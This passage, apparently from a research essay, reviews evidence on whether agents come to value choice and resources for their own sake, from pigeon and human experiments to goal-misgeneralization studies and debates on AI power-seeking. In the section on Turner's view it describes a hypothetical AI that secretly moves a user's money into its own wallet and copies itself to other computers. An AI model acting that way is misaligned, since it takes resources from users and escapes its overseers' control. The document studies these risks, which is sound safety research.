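A third experiment reduced people's control. All pictures paid 75% of the time, so no choice affected the reward. In some blocks, the computer swapped the chosen picture for the other one 15% or 30% of the time, on both sides. Without swaps, people picked the free side 69% of the time. In the blocks with swaps, this fell by 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, but the drop was not significant.

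If people's preference tracked empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of control, it would have changed much more. Someone who always gets the picture they pick has 1 bit of control over which picture appears. With 15% of pictures swapped they have 0.39 bits, and with 30% only 0.12. At 30%, people had lost almost nine tenths of their control by this measure, but their preference hardly changed.

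Participants did react to the swaps in other ways. When swaps were common, they were less likely to switch to the free side after a trial on the forced side. On the free side, they normally repeated a picture more often if it had just paid, but after a swap they tended to repeat their choice whether or not it had paid. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to a sense of control, though people may simply have ignored results they hadn't caused.

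### Actions that make a difference

A choice between two buttons that do the same thing gives a person nothing to control. Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, measures how much a choice matters by its instrumental divergence, which is the difference between the outcomes that the available actions tend to produce. For two actions, it is

D = ½ Σ p₁ log₂(p₁/m) + ½ Σ p₂ log₂(p₂/m)

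Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of an outcome under each action, m is the average of the two, and the sums run over all outcomes. Suppose one slot machine gives a red token 70% of the time and a green one 30% of the time, while another gives blue 70% of the time and green 30%. A red or blue token shows which machine you played, which is worth 1 bit, and a green one shows nothing. The divergence is therefore 0.7 bits. Two identical machines have a divergence of 0. (The measure is the information that the outcome carries about the action if you play both machines equally often, so it is closely related to empowerment.)

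In an experiment at the University of California, Irvine, 24 students chose between rooms that each had two machines dispensing coloured tokens. The tokens stood for imaginary money, and their values sometimes changed after a student had committed to a room. When the rooms paid the same on average, the students clearly preferred the one whose machines differed in how often they gave each colour. In a second experiment, the preference disappeared if the computer played the machines in that room, so the students weren't simply attracted to a wider range of colours.

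In some rounds, the room with identical machines paid $2.30 on average and the room with different machines paid $1.95, and the students didn't reliably pick either. They may not have been giving up money for control, because $1.95 is the average from playing at random between a machine that paid $2.30 and one that paid $1.60. A student who always played the better machine would have earned as much there as in the other room.

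When token values change, machines that give different tokens are also useful to someone who doesn't value control for its own sake. Suppose a red token and a blue token are each worth 1 or −1, independently and with equal chances, and you learn their values only after entering a room with two machines. If both machines always give red, you earn 0 on average. If one gives red and the other blue, you can play whichever is better. You then earn 1 three times in four and lose 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The token values are like a reward function that the agent doesn't know yet, so the same reasoning explains why a state with more options has more POWER.

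*Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (Liljeholm, 2022) tested this reasoning against the idea that control is a reward in itself. In a similar game, 120 people saw each machine's chances as a pie chart, and learned what the colours were worth only after picking a room. A model that averaged over the possible values of the colours fitted their choices better than one that added a reward for divergence, and it also earned more in simulations. An earlier brain-imaging study by Norton and Liljeholm had favoured the reward for divergence, but as Liljeholm describes it, the rival models in that study were sensitive only to money.

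The planning model doesn't fully explain people's choices. It still included a separate bonus for playing the machines oneself. People also avoided rooms with identical machines when the computer was playing, which neither model predicts. The preference for different machines was small. People picked the room with the greater difference 58% of the time when they played themselves and 54% when the computer played.

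### Where the preference might come from

Neither curiosity nor a taste for variety fits these results well. In *Freedom and knowledge*, Catania (1975) found that pigeons preferred informative stimuli to uninformative ones, as well as free choice to forced choice, but Catania and Sagvolden's two sets of keys were equally informative. In the human experiments, people had learned during practice what the pictures paid, so any curiosity should have faded, yet their preference for the free side mostly held steady throughout the test. They also liked the free side just as much when the computer varied its choices on the forced side, which counts against a taste for variety.

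Overestimation from maximising, which makes an agent overrate a choice between noisy estimates, can explain a preference for the free side only when the options are about equally good. But people preferred the free side even when one picture always paid and the other never did. An entropy bonus has the same problem. With a weight of 0.2, it would add 0.139 to the value of the free side in the first row of the table, 0.016 in the second and 0.001 in the third, but people's preference was about the same in all three. The theory that people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen also fails here, because this seems to happen only after close decisions.

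Munuera and colleagues explain the preference for the free side by a bonus that people place on rewards they obtain through their own choices. Of the 41 people in the first experiment who preferred the free side overall, 33 were best described by a model with such a bonus. That model also fitted better than one with a fixed habit of picking the free side. In effect, the bonus changes the reward itself, so more experience wouldn't remove the preference. The model describes how people behave, but not where the bonus comes from.

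Catania and Sagvolden suggest two possible origins for the preference for free choice. Evolution may have favoured animals that have it, or each animal may learn that whatever it currently prefers is more often available when it has a choice. The second explanation is the same as the argument about rooms with many doors. An animal that usually picks the best available option does better with two options than with one, so it could come to value having two options more highly, even when the second adds nothing.

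The experiment with the yellow key fits this account quite well. In the training just before the test, the yellow key had given food when presented alone, and the red key hadn't. A pigeon that estimates the value of a situation by adding up the values of its keys would prefer green and yellow to green and red, although it would do equally well in both.

Catania, de Souza and Ono object that if a preference for choice came from a history in which more alternatives were better, or from the number of keys that had given food, it should grow with the number of keys. Earlier experiments didn't reliably find this. This is a strong objection to the idea that pigeons simply add up keys, because a third key should then add as much as the second. But if pigeons have instead learned how useful choice usually is, a third key could add less. For example, when prizes are worth random amounts between 0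 and 1, a third option raises the average best prize by only 0.08, half as much as the second. If the second key moves a pigeon's share of pecks from 50% to 52.5%, a third might move it by little more than one further point, which would be easy to miss.

Learned estimates of control can carry over from one situation to another. Englund and Cronin cite Seligman and Maier's experiments, in which dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later didn't try to escape shocks they could have avoided. These dogs underrated control, which is the opposite of the coin agent's mistake. The error can persist for the same reason as the last 0.12 points of the coin agent's leftover value, because a dog that doesn't try to escape won't find out that it can.

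But this doesn't show that the liking for choice is learned. Englund and Cronin favour an evolutionary explanation, in which control is a psychological need because it helped animals survive in unpredictable surroundings. Ordinary animals would like choice under either explanation, since even a pigeon that is new to experiments has had a chance to learn that a second source of food is useful. To test whether the liking is learned or evolved, researchers would need animals that had never benefited from having a choice, and none of these experiments used any.

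### Wants that outlast their use

Money is the most familiar example of a means that people seem to want for itself. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained this in 1953 with the idea of a generalised reinforcer. A signal that has regularly come before food can itself strengthen behaviour, but mainly while the animal is hungry. A generalised reinforcer has come before many different rewards, so it works whenever the animal or person needs at least one of them.

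Suppose an animal has five needs, each unmet half the time, independently of the others. A token that buys only food is useful half the time, while one that serves all five needs is useful 97% of the time. The animal could therefore pursue the second token almost constantly, even if it wanted the token only to meet its needs. Likewise, constant pursuit of money is poor evidence that a person wants it regardless of their needs.

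Skinner also claimed that generalised reinforcers can keep their power after they stop leading to other rewards, and gave the example of a miser who would rather starve than part with his money. The miser may have a context-free want for money, or he may fear future poverty, and an anecdote isn't enough to tell which.

Shin and Ariely studied a similar want for options in 2004. Players of a computer game had a limited number of clicks, which they could use to earn small sums in any of three rooms or to move between rooms. When doors shrank and eventually vanished if neglected, players spent more clicks keeping them open, although those clicks earned nothing and the rooms were of little interest. The tendency persisted even when players had experience with the game and information about what the rooms paid, which makes it a better candidate than most for a want that doesn't depend on context.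 However, the last of the four experiments suggested that people dislike losing an option more than they value flexibility.

In 2018, Navarro, Tran and Baz ran two more experiments in which options vanished if people neglected them. A standard learning model described people's choices very well when the options were permanent, but their choices departed from it systematically when options could vanish.

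Capuchins behave similarly. In an experiment by Perdue and Brown that Englund and Cronin describe, monkeys chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same amount of food overall. If a monkey kept choosing one icon, the other shrank and eventually disappeared, but choosing the shrinking icon restored it to full size. The monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less before it could disappear. Doing so didn't reduce their food on average, so the experiment shows that they cared about the option but not that they would give up food to keep it.

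Hsee and colleagues (2013) tested whether people earn more than they can use. Volunteers could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they had to eat in the laboratory or leave behind. Those who could earn quickly earned far more than they ate. People worked about the same amount whatever the rate of pay, apparently stopping when they were tired rather than when they had enough. Asking them to think about what they would do with the chocolates reduced the excess and made them happier. If they had strongly wanted chocolates in general, that question should not have reduced the excess, so the overearning looks more like a habit of working than a sign that they valued having a stock of chocolates.

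### What carries over to artificial agents

These results show that a creature that learns can come to like choice in general, but animals and people also inherit traits, and evolution could have given them a bonus for choosing or a readiness to learn one. A trained agent starts with neither unless its designers supply it, for example as an entropy bonus or a reward for empowerment. Neither of these rewards matches how people behaved when one picture always paid or when the computer swapped their choices, so copying the human preference would take a different reward.

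The learned explanations carry over more easily to trained agents. An agent whose past choices were useful could learn to value having several actions available, as the yellow key's effect on the pigeons suggests. But an animal's needs change throughout the day as it gets hungry, thirsty or cold, so it has more chances to learn that alternatives are useful than an agent that always earns the same reward for the same thing.

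An agent that trains where its actions make no difference may instead learn to stop trying, as the dogs did. An agent that keeps acting at random one time in ten has some protection, because it will sometimes try to escape by chance and discover that it can.

The preference is also weak. Pigeons moved about 2.5% of their pecks, and people gave up rewards that had little effect on their pay. A preference this weak changes a choice only when the options are otherwise nearly equal, though Catania, de Souza and Ono point out that it could still have a large cumulative effect if it acts all the time.

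Overearning could be worse in an artificial agent than in a person. Hsee and colleagues' volunteers stopped because they got tired, and most artificial agents don't get tired. An agent with the same habit would keep collecting until something else stopped it, such as the end of its task or a correction from further training.

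## Do trained agents keep collecting resources they cannot use?

Hsee and colleagues' volunteers earned chocolates they would never eat. At least three studies have put trained agents in a similar position. The agents learned to collect something because it helped them get reward, and then entered a situation with more of it than they could use. Some agents in every study kept collecting, although in two of the studies agents with different training did not.

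### Keys that open nothing

The first study is the test with keys and boxes that Ngo and colleagues describe. Barnett suggested it in 2019, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues carried it out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The boxes are chests in a maze, and the agent earns reward only for opening them. The top right corner of the screen displays the agent's unspent keys.

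The agent trained on 100,000 different mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent learned nothing further during the test.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys in the display, and spent the rest of the game trying while chests stayed shut. It scored much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues say it learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They don't count the surplus keys it picked up, so it isn't clear how strong the tendency was.

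The agent's preference for useless keys may not have been very strong, because most of the detours reduced its discounted reward only slightly. Its discount rate was 0.999, so walking 50 extra steps before opening the last chest makes that chest worth about 5% less. An agent would make this detour if it valued a useless key at more than a twentieth of a chest. Chasing the keys in the display was a much worse mistake, because it made the agent miss whole chests.

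### Shields without monsters

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields, which earn no points. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

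Shah and colleagues trained agents on games of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step games. Agents trained on 25-step games collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random, which suggests they took only the ones they happened to walk over.

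Monsters are almost always on the grid during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short games had hardly ever encountered useless shields. In longer games, trained agents often destroy all the monsters after that point, so they create the unfamiliar situation themselves by using their shields well.

The agents trained on short games didn't ignore apples. Shah and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as falling between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. This would be expected if training had split the value of a shield between shields in general and shields when monsters are present, as gradient descent from zero did with the coins.

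### How many exceptions training needs

In the key maze that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training prevented the mistake only if about 10% or more of the training mazes had surplus keys. This may be partly because the mistake barely lowers the average score when such mazes are rare. Suppose an agent that overvalues keys loses a quarter of the best possible score in mazes with surplus keys and nothing in the others. Its average loss is 2.5% if 10% of the mazes have surplus keys, but only 0.25% if 1% do, which training can easily fail to correct.

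Methods that replay the mazes where the agent does worst can work with a smaller share of surplus-key mazes, provided they judge the best possible score correctly. To find that score exactly, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had a program check 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze. Their most flexible method used these scores to pick out the mazes where the agent did worst, then made slightly altered copies to train on. This worked even when only one in 100,000 of the original mazes had surplus keys, the lowest share above zero that they tested. The method still needed at least a few mazes with surplus keys, or a way of altering mazes that could produce some.

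Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on mazes with surplus keys. These agents did poorly when keys were scarce, so an agent can learn to value a resource too little as well as too much.

### Comparison with the coin agent

In the coin example, how much the agent still valued coins it couldn't spend depended on whether it had met shut shops. In the key maze, another key is useful only while the agent has fewer keys than there are chests left to open, which corresponds to the shop being open. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent only in mazes where this was true, so "keys" and "keys that can still open a chest" predicted reward equally well. The table sorts the experiments by how often the agents met cases where the resource was no longer useful.

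| Training | Situations where the resource was useless | Leftover value in the coin example | What the agents did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, twice as many chests as keys | None | Some, depending on the features and starting weights | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training, surplus keys in well under 10% of mazes | Rare | None in the end, but some until training is long enough | Collected too many keys |
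| Shah and colleagues, 25-step games | Rare | None in the end, but some until training is long enough | Collected extra shields and fewer apples |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary training, surplus keys in 10% of mazes or more | Common | None | Largely avoided the mistake |
| Shah and colleagues, 100-step and 200-step games | Common | None | Picked up shields at the rate of random movement |

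A network is most likely to depart from the calculations in rare cases. In the coin example, one shut town in a thousand was enough to remove the leftover value eventually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested something similar in their maze with cheese and a dish. When the two were apart in one training maze in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing agents that went to the dish, but only after 200 million steps. When such mazes were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training worked less well than 200 million steps with most of the methods that replay the agent's worst mazes.

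The same maze supports another prediction from the coin example, that the agent puts more value on whatever takes up more of its input. In the main experiments, the input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. If all seven signals always agree, gradient descent from zero gives them equal weights, so the dish gets six sevenths of the value. If the input shows each position once, the dish gets half. Agents with ordinary training were fairly good at finding the cheese when the input showed the dish's position once, and much worse when it showed it more often. A dish isn't a resource, but a key may also stand out more to a network than the relation between keys and chests.

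### Other explanations for the collecting

The agent that chased the keys in the display seems to have mistaken them for keys in the maze. It had probably seen few unused keys in training, when it always had chests to open with them. This could explain the chases, but not the detours to real keys. Agents that can't confuse displayed items with real ones also collect more than they can use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agent its stock of keys in a separate layer of the input, and Shah and colleagues gave theirs the number of shields it held.

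However, an agent can receive this number and make little use of it. As long as every key opens a chest, the agent only needs to know whether it has a key, so training gives it no reason to compare its keys with the remaining chests. It can see all its keys but may lack the idea of having enough.

Agents could also collect out of habit, without valuing what they collect. Langosco and colleagues' agent chooses its moves with a policy and uses its critic, which estimates value, only in training. They compared the two in CoinRun, the platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall at the end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right all 114 times.

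A policy and its critic can learn different things from the same rewards. Langosco and colleagues didn't compare the two in the key maze, and neither of the other studies reports how highly its agents valued a useless key or shield. The experiments are good evidence that agents keep collecting resources they cannot use, but weaker evidence that leftover value is the cause, since a policy could learn to walk towards keys without it.

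Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to go for keys because keys are a less sparse goal than opened chests. An agent has to pick up at least one key for every chest it opens, and early in training, when it moves almost at random, it must pick up many keys that it never uses. But it gets no reward for those keys, so they could guide its learning only if something in the agent already assigned them value, such as a critic whose estimate rises when the agent picks one up. This explanation therefore fits well with learned value. Sparse reward isn't necessary for the mistake, though, because the agents in the monster game could earn points from apples from the start.

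Agents may have picked up some of the surplus keys only because the keys were in their path. The mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used have 169 squares, about 127 of them open, and a maze with surplus keys has ten keys and only three chests. An agent that is bad at finding the chests will walk over several keys as it searches. The researchers measured the average number of keys agents were carrying, which can't fully distinguish keys picked up during a search for chests from keys the agents sought out. The comparison with random movement makes the result about shields more convincing.

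Finally, the collecting could be a reasonable precaution. An agent trained on 25-step games had hardly ever seen the grid without monsters, and nothing in its training showed that they wouldn't come back.

### Would broader training remove the mistake?

Thorstad takes a reassuring view of the key experiment. He accepts that a simple agent trained on one game may come to want keys in themselves. But as systems become more capable and train in a broader range of environments, he argues, such mistakes become fewer and less likely, as they do in people. He thinks that a language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge is unlikely to hoard keys, since any current model can explain why that would be wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, and it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game gives points for chests. (Thorstad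 describes the original agent as ignoring the chests, which goes further than the published result. It still opened some.)

The experiments largely support him. Longer games removed the agents' preference for shields. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the mistake. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

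But training has to vary in the right way. The agent in the keys-and-chests experiment trained on 100,000 different mazes, but chests outnumbered keys in all of them, so the variety didn't help. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training, and that it is hard to anticipate which will matter. Thorstad's case is strongest for language models, because human writing describes many misers and useless hoards.

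An experiment with a language model by Shah and colleagues counts somewhat against him. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. According to the instructions, the computer gives the answer once all the values are known. Gopher did well on new expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked pointless questions, such as what 6 was before it evaluated 6 + 2.

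Information is a resource too, and after ten examples in which asking for it was always useful, Gopher asked for it where it had no use. The parallel isn't exact, because Gopher was following a pattern in its prompt, not a tendency learned from reward. Gopher is also several years old, and newer models may not do this. Still, Gopher would have made the mistake while doing a task, whereas Thorstad only asked GPT-4o what it would do. A model could answer his question correctly and still collect too many keys when it plays.

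People aren't a wholly reassuring comparison either. Hsee and colleagues' volunteers had a lifetime of varied experience and still earned too many chocolates.

Thorstad adds that no known example involves an error nearly as large as disempowering humanity would require. That seems right about keys and shields, where the agents' errors lost them some points in a game. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues, drawing on Ngo and colleagues, note that if training makes an agent more competent in new situations without correcting its goal, the agent becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal.

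These studies mostly don't test how the mistake changes as agents get larger. The agents that collected keys and shields were small networks, each trained on a single game. In 2022, Shah and colleagues called for research on larger systems. They also acknowledged that they had designed many of their examples to produce the mistake, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. Thorstad supports his claim about scale with an argument and an exchange with a chatbot, not with an experiment in which a broadly trained agent could collect surplus keys.

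### When learning continues

The agents' weights stayed fixed in these tests, so even a hundred repetitions of the mistake wouldn't be evidence of a context-free want.

Shah and colleagues let learning continue in the experiment with the tree-chopping agent that Ngo and colleagues mention. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops. There are at most ten trees, and new ones appear faster when more are standing. A new tree appears on about 22% of steps when five are left, about 9% when one is left, and about one step in a million when none are left. Unlike keys, trees give the agent reward directly, but it can still chop too many.

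The agent cut down all the trees in most copies of its world, then earned almost nothing for a long time. In the end it usually kept six to nine standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that no tree could appear once all were gone, the agent still cut down the last one and never recovered, because it had nothing left to learn from.

An agent can learn about useless keys more easily than about missing trees, because it can keep finding that surplus keys open nothing. None of the three studies took an agent that had learned to collect keys or shields, continued training it where they were useless, and measured how long it kept collecting them. The closest evidence comes from agents that encountered surplus keys or monster-free grids throughout training, and these mostly learned to leave the useless items alone.

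## Does training produce one drive for power or many situation-bound habits?

The agents that collected surplus keys and shields had each trained on a single game, so their collecting could be a habit specific to that game. An agent trained on thousands of tasks might end up with thousands of such habits, or one general aim behind them all. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and which one develops affects what the agent would do with a resource it has never seen.

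### Habits that switch on in particular situations

In the essay series *Shard Theory*, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argue that training builds many separate influences on an agent's choices. In their account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it rather than giving the agent a goal, and these computations become active again in similar situations. They call such a set of computations a shard.

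Their main example is a baby that grabs juice it can see. Reward strengthens the grabbing. One day the baby happens to turn round when it knows there is juice behind it, and the reward that follows strengthens the turning too. The baby ends up looking for juice that is out of sight. Once it learns to plan, each active shard makes it more likely to choose the plans that used to lead to that shard's kind of reward. The juice shard has a lot of influence when the baby has juice in mind and very little otherwise.

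On AXRP, Quintin Pope divides people's values into the plans that come to mind and the preferences between those plans. Someone trying to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters long before any plan that gets her out dead. In a trained agent, coins could affect only which plans come to mind. The agent might keep thinking of routes that pass by coins because those routes used to work, even though coins don't affect which route it prefers. It would then pick up useless coins whenever it didn't think of a better route.

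Critics of shard theory have complained about a gap in its account of how shards develop. One forum commenter noted that the theory starts with simple rules, such as going to a diamond if one is nearby, and ends with shards that negotiate with one another like rational agents, with little explanation of how the rules become such shards. Turner agreed that the gap is substantial.

### Habits that merge

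In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo describes one way an agent could pass through this middle stage, which he thinks shard theory's supporters neglect. The agent may learn to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest human example is the utilitarian, who starts with the same mixed moral intuitions as everyone else and ends up caring mainly about total welfare.

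Ngo suggests that an AI system could learn to like exploring, getting access to more tools and stockpiling resources because each of these brought reward in training. These values could then merge into "gaining power over the world". But merging doesn't have to produce a drive for power. In another of his examples, human morality and a liking for cooperation with other AI systems merge into benevolence.

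He thinks simplicity favours merging values, since training tends to find simple solutions. What he calls conservatism works against merging, because gradient descent changes a network's values slowly and developers may not want systems whose values shift suddenly. He suspects that AI systems will merge their values less than people do, because networks have more room to store separate ones. People mainly merge their moral views and rarely try to unify their tastes in food.

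Ngo also describes the reverse process. Suppose an AI system has learned to value resources in general and then trains only in environments where money is the sole resource. Valuing money now earns as much reward as valuing resources in general, and if valuing money is simpler, the broader value could disappear.

The coin agent shows how narrow training might shrink a general value without removing it. After learning that a coin and a key are each worth 1, the agent had a weight of 2/3 on the feature they share and 1/3 on the feature unique to each. Suppose it then trains only on coins, using weight decay, a common method that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The key's own weight fades to 0, because nothing renews it. The shared weight and the coin's own weight still have to add up to about 1, and the smallest weights that do so are 1/2 each. The value of a key therefore falls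 from 1 to 1/2, and the value of an unfamiliar resource falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

In the comments on Ngo's essay, one reader asked why an agent that values three things would rewrite itself to value a fourth that summarises them. The agent might use the summary as a shortcut, but it would keep checking it against the original values. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob may find it convenient to work for a stronger economy, but it would still do so for their sake. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them. Darwin's theory, for example, both summarised and changed people's muddled idea that organisms suited their surroundings.

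If an agent uses "more resources" as a shortcut for getting bread and keeps checking that the shortcut works, it will drop it in a town with no bread. If it stops checking, it will keep seeking resources there, exactly as it would if it still valued them after they had stopped being useful for getting bread.

Another forum exchange gives a reason agents might merge their habits as they become more capable. A camper who hears crunching in a forest at night becomes alert without knowing why. If the camper works out that the point of being alert is to avoid an ambush, they can also look out for strange smells and moving grass, and ignore the crunching in a forest they know has no predators. An explicit aim works in more places than the habits it came from, so training in varied and difficult surroundings may favour agents that have explicit aims.

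### What each picture predicts on an unfamiliar island

Suppose the coin agent lands on an island where people pay with shells and nobody accepts coins. A coin lies by the road, the beach has plenty of shells, and the owner of the only bakery is willing to sell the business. The table shows what to expect if the agent has many habits, if its only aim is bread, and if its only aim is power.

| Opportunity | Many habits | One aim: bread | One aim: power |
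|---|---|---|---|
| A coin that buys nothing | Takes it if the road looks like the roads at home | Leaves it once it knows about the shells | Leaves it once it knows about the shells |
| Shells, which buy bread | Ignores them until they have led to bread a few times | Collects enough for the bread it can use | Collects as many as it can |
| The bakery | Ignores it | Buys it if that brings more bread | Buys it even if that leaves it with less bread |

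The useless coin would attract an agent acting from habit, but not one that wanted power and understood the island. Collecting useless keys is therefore better evidence of a habit than of a general drive for power. An agent with a general drive for power would take more shells than it could ever spend.

The columns are extremes. A habit with a broad trigger, such as "things that people trade", would apply to shells on the first day. The coin agent was a mixture from the start, with a shared weight for coins everywhere and a small weight for each town.

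### Power for its own sake

In 2024 Turner proposed a view between these columns. He starts from habits, as shard theory does, but thinks that tasks reward gathering power so often that training produces a broad tendency to seek it for its own sake. This is the last of his six premises about AI systems that act for a user.

Turner illustrates a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the system reserves a little more computing power than it needs, just in case. It negotiates too aggressively, which damages relationships the user will need later. When it earns money for the user, it moves a small amount into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner describes this as more like a statistical bias than a plan, since almost any of these decisions, apart from the Bitcoin transfers, could be an innocent mistake.

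In the strong form, the system copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original. It might say that this is the best way to serve the user, and believe it. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The system could do this without any long-term plan against humanity, and it might care about people and still take a bit more power each time.

He draws a parallel with flattery. People reward chatbots for answers they approve of, flattering answers often win approval, and chatbots trained this way tend to flatter. He thinks agents come to seek power in the same way, because they are rewarded for completing tasks and power often helps them do so.

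Turner predicts that agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves, will be easier to steer towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also predicts that they will seek power outside the situations they trained in, but in ways that don't seem to belong to a larger plan for gaining power. He admits that both predictions are vague, but says their failure would be at least some evidence against his view. He thinks they should apply to systems built within three years, which leaves them open until 2027.

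### A drive or ordinary prudence?

The main objection on the forum was that these illustrations don't require a desire for power. An agent that serves huge numbers of people in unpredictable circumstances ought to keep reserves, just as people buy insurance and programmers add checks that usually prove unnecessary. The commenter thought both predictions had already come true of ordinary language models, because they are easy to steer towards almost anything and often follow useful rules without a larger plan.

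The commenter also doubted that the distinction makes sense inside a network. Every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. A muscle contracts when it receives a signal, and we don't say that it wants to contract for its own sake.

Another commenter passed on Turner's reply that the desire belongs to the whole agent, not to small parts of the network. The parts that training has strengthened steer the agent towards power whether or not any larger plan needs it. The original commenter still couldn't see the difference. A third suggested that Turner was describing a bias, in which the agent seeks power too much because doing so works so often.

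The objection is right about any single decision. Suppose using an extra hour of computing lowers the agent's score by 1 point, and an experiment that overruns without it lowers the score by 20. The extra hour prevents an average loss of 2 points if one experiment in ten overruns, so it is worth using, but only 0.2 points if one in a hundred does, so it isn't. Someone who sees the agent use the extra hour once can't tell which case applies, and neither can the agent until it has run many experiments. We can tell the two explanations apart only if the agent keeps using extra hours after its own records show that overruns are rare.

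The objection is weaker for the Bitcoin wallet, because money the user doesn't know about is no insurance for the user's task. But Turner invented that example, so it only illustrates what evidence for his view would look like.

### Two pulls inside a maze-solving network

The best evidence for separate influences comes from a small network that solves mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two at a fork. Three distances (from the corner to the cheese, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line) predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of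 the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. Turner, who worked on the study, sees this as evidence for shards. But an agent with a single estimate of value could behave in much the same way. Suppose it values the cheese at 0.6 and the corner at 0.9, and each step of distance reduces a value by 5%. If the cheese is 5 steps away and the corner 20, the cheese is worth 0.46 and the corner 0.32, so the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is instead 15 steps away, it is worth only 0.28, and the agent goes to the corner.

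The straight-line distance is harder to explain in this way. It helped predict the agent's choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. Cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away, and an agent that estimated its return correctly would consider only the walking distance. Mini and colleagues think that seeing the cheese nearby triggers a tendency to move towards it. Alternatively, the network may be bad at working out routes and use the straight-line distance as a substitute.

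Mini and colleagues also changed the pull from inside the network. About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 grids of activity seemed to follow the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the activity in these grids with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese had been somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it had been in the same place.

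They could redirect the agent by raising one number out of 32,768, at the grid point corresponding to the place they wanted it to go. This often worked, but it failed for some places and was less effective further from the route to the top right corner. Moving the cheese always had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's position.

Researchers can partly adjust the agent's pull towards the cheese while its old pull towards the corner remains, which is close to what shard theory describes. However, the cheese was the source of the agent's reward, and a network could store its goals in this way and still treat all resources alike.

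### Do language models value means for their ends?

The idea that values merge has some support from language models. Mazeika and colleagues studied how 23 models chose between written outcomes and found that more capable models chose more consistently. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they rated highest more than 60% of the time.

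An agent can have consistent preferences without having a single aim. If it adds up separate weights for bread, coins and lamps, its preferences will never be circular, even if each weight came from a different habit. If more capable models were merging their values into a desire for power, you might also expect them to like power more than less capable models do, but the study didn't find this.

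The study's test of instrumental value addresses the question more directly. Suppose one starting state leads to the good ending 70% of the time and a second leads to it 20% of the time. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 0.7 and 0.2 to anyone who values them only for where they lead. Larger models' ratings came closer to this pattern, as long as the probabilities were realistic.

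This is reasonable evidence that larger models rate means roughly according to the results they usually lead to. It doesn't show that the models work out these ratings from how much they value the ends. A model might have learned that a situation is good because good things usually follow it in the training text. Its ratings would then agree with realistic probabilities and disagree with unrealistic ones, which is what the test found. The coin agent would pass such a test in ordinary towns but still overvalue a coin in a town that is shut.

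### Is power an easy direction to steer in?

Turner's first prediction calls for a comparison between power and other aims. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a small comparison of this kind, although its purpose was to compare steering methods. It tested the usual method, which shifts a model's internal activity in a fixed direction, and a new one, which moves that activity along a curved path fitted to examples. The models answered two-option questions, and the table shows how many percentage points each method added to the probability of the answer that matched the target behaviour.

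| Behaviour | Llama 3.2 (1B), fixed direction | Llama 3.2 (1B), curved path | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed direction | Phi-3.5-mini, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

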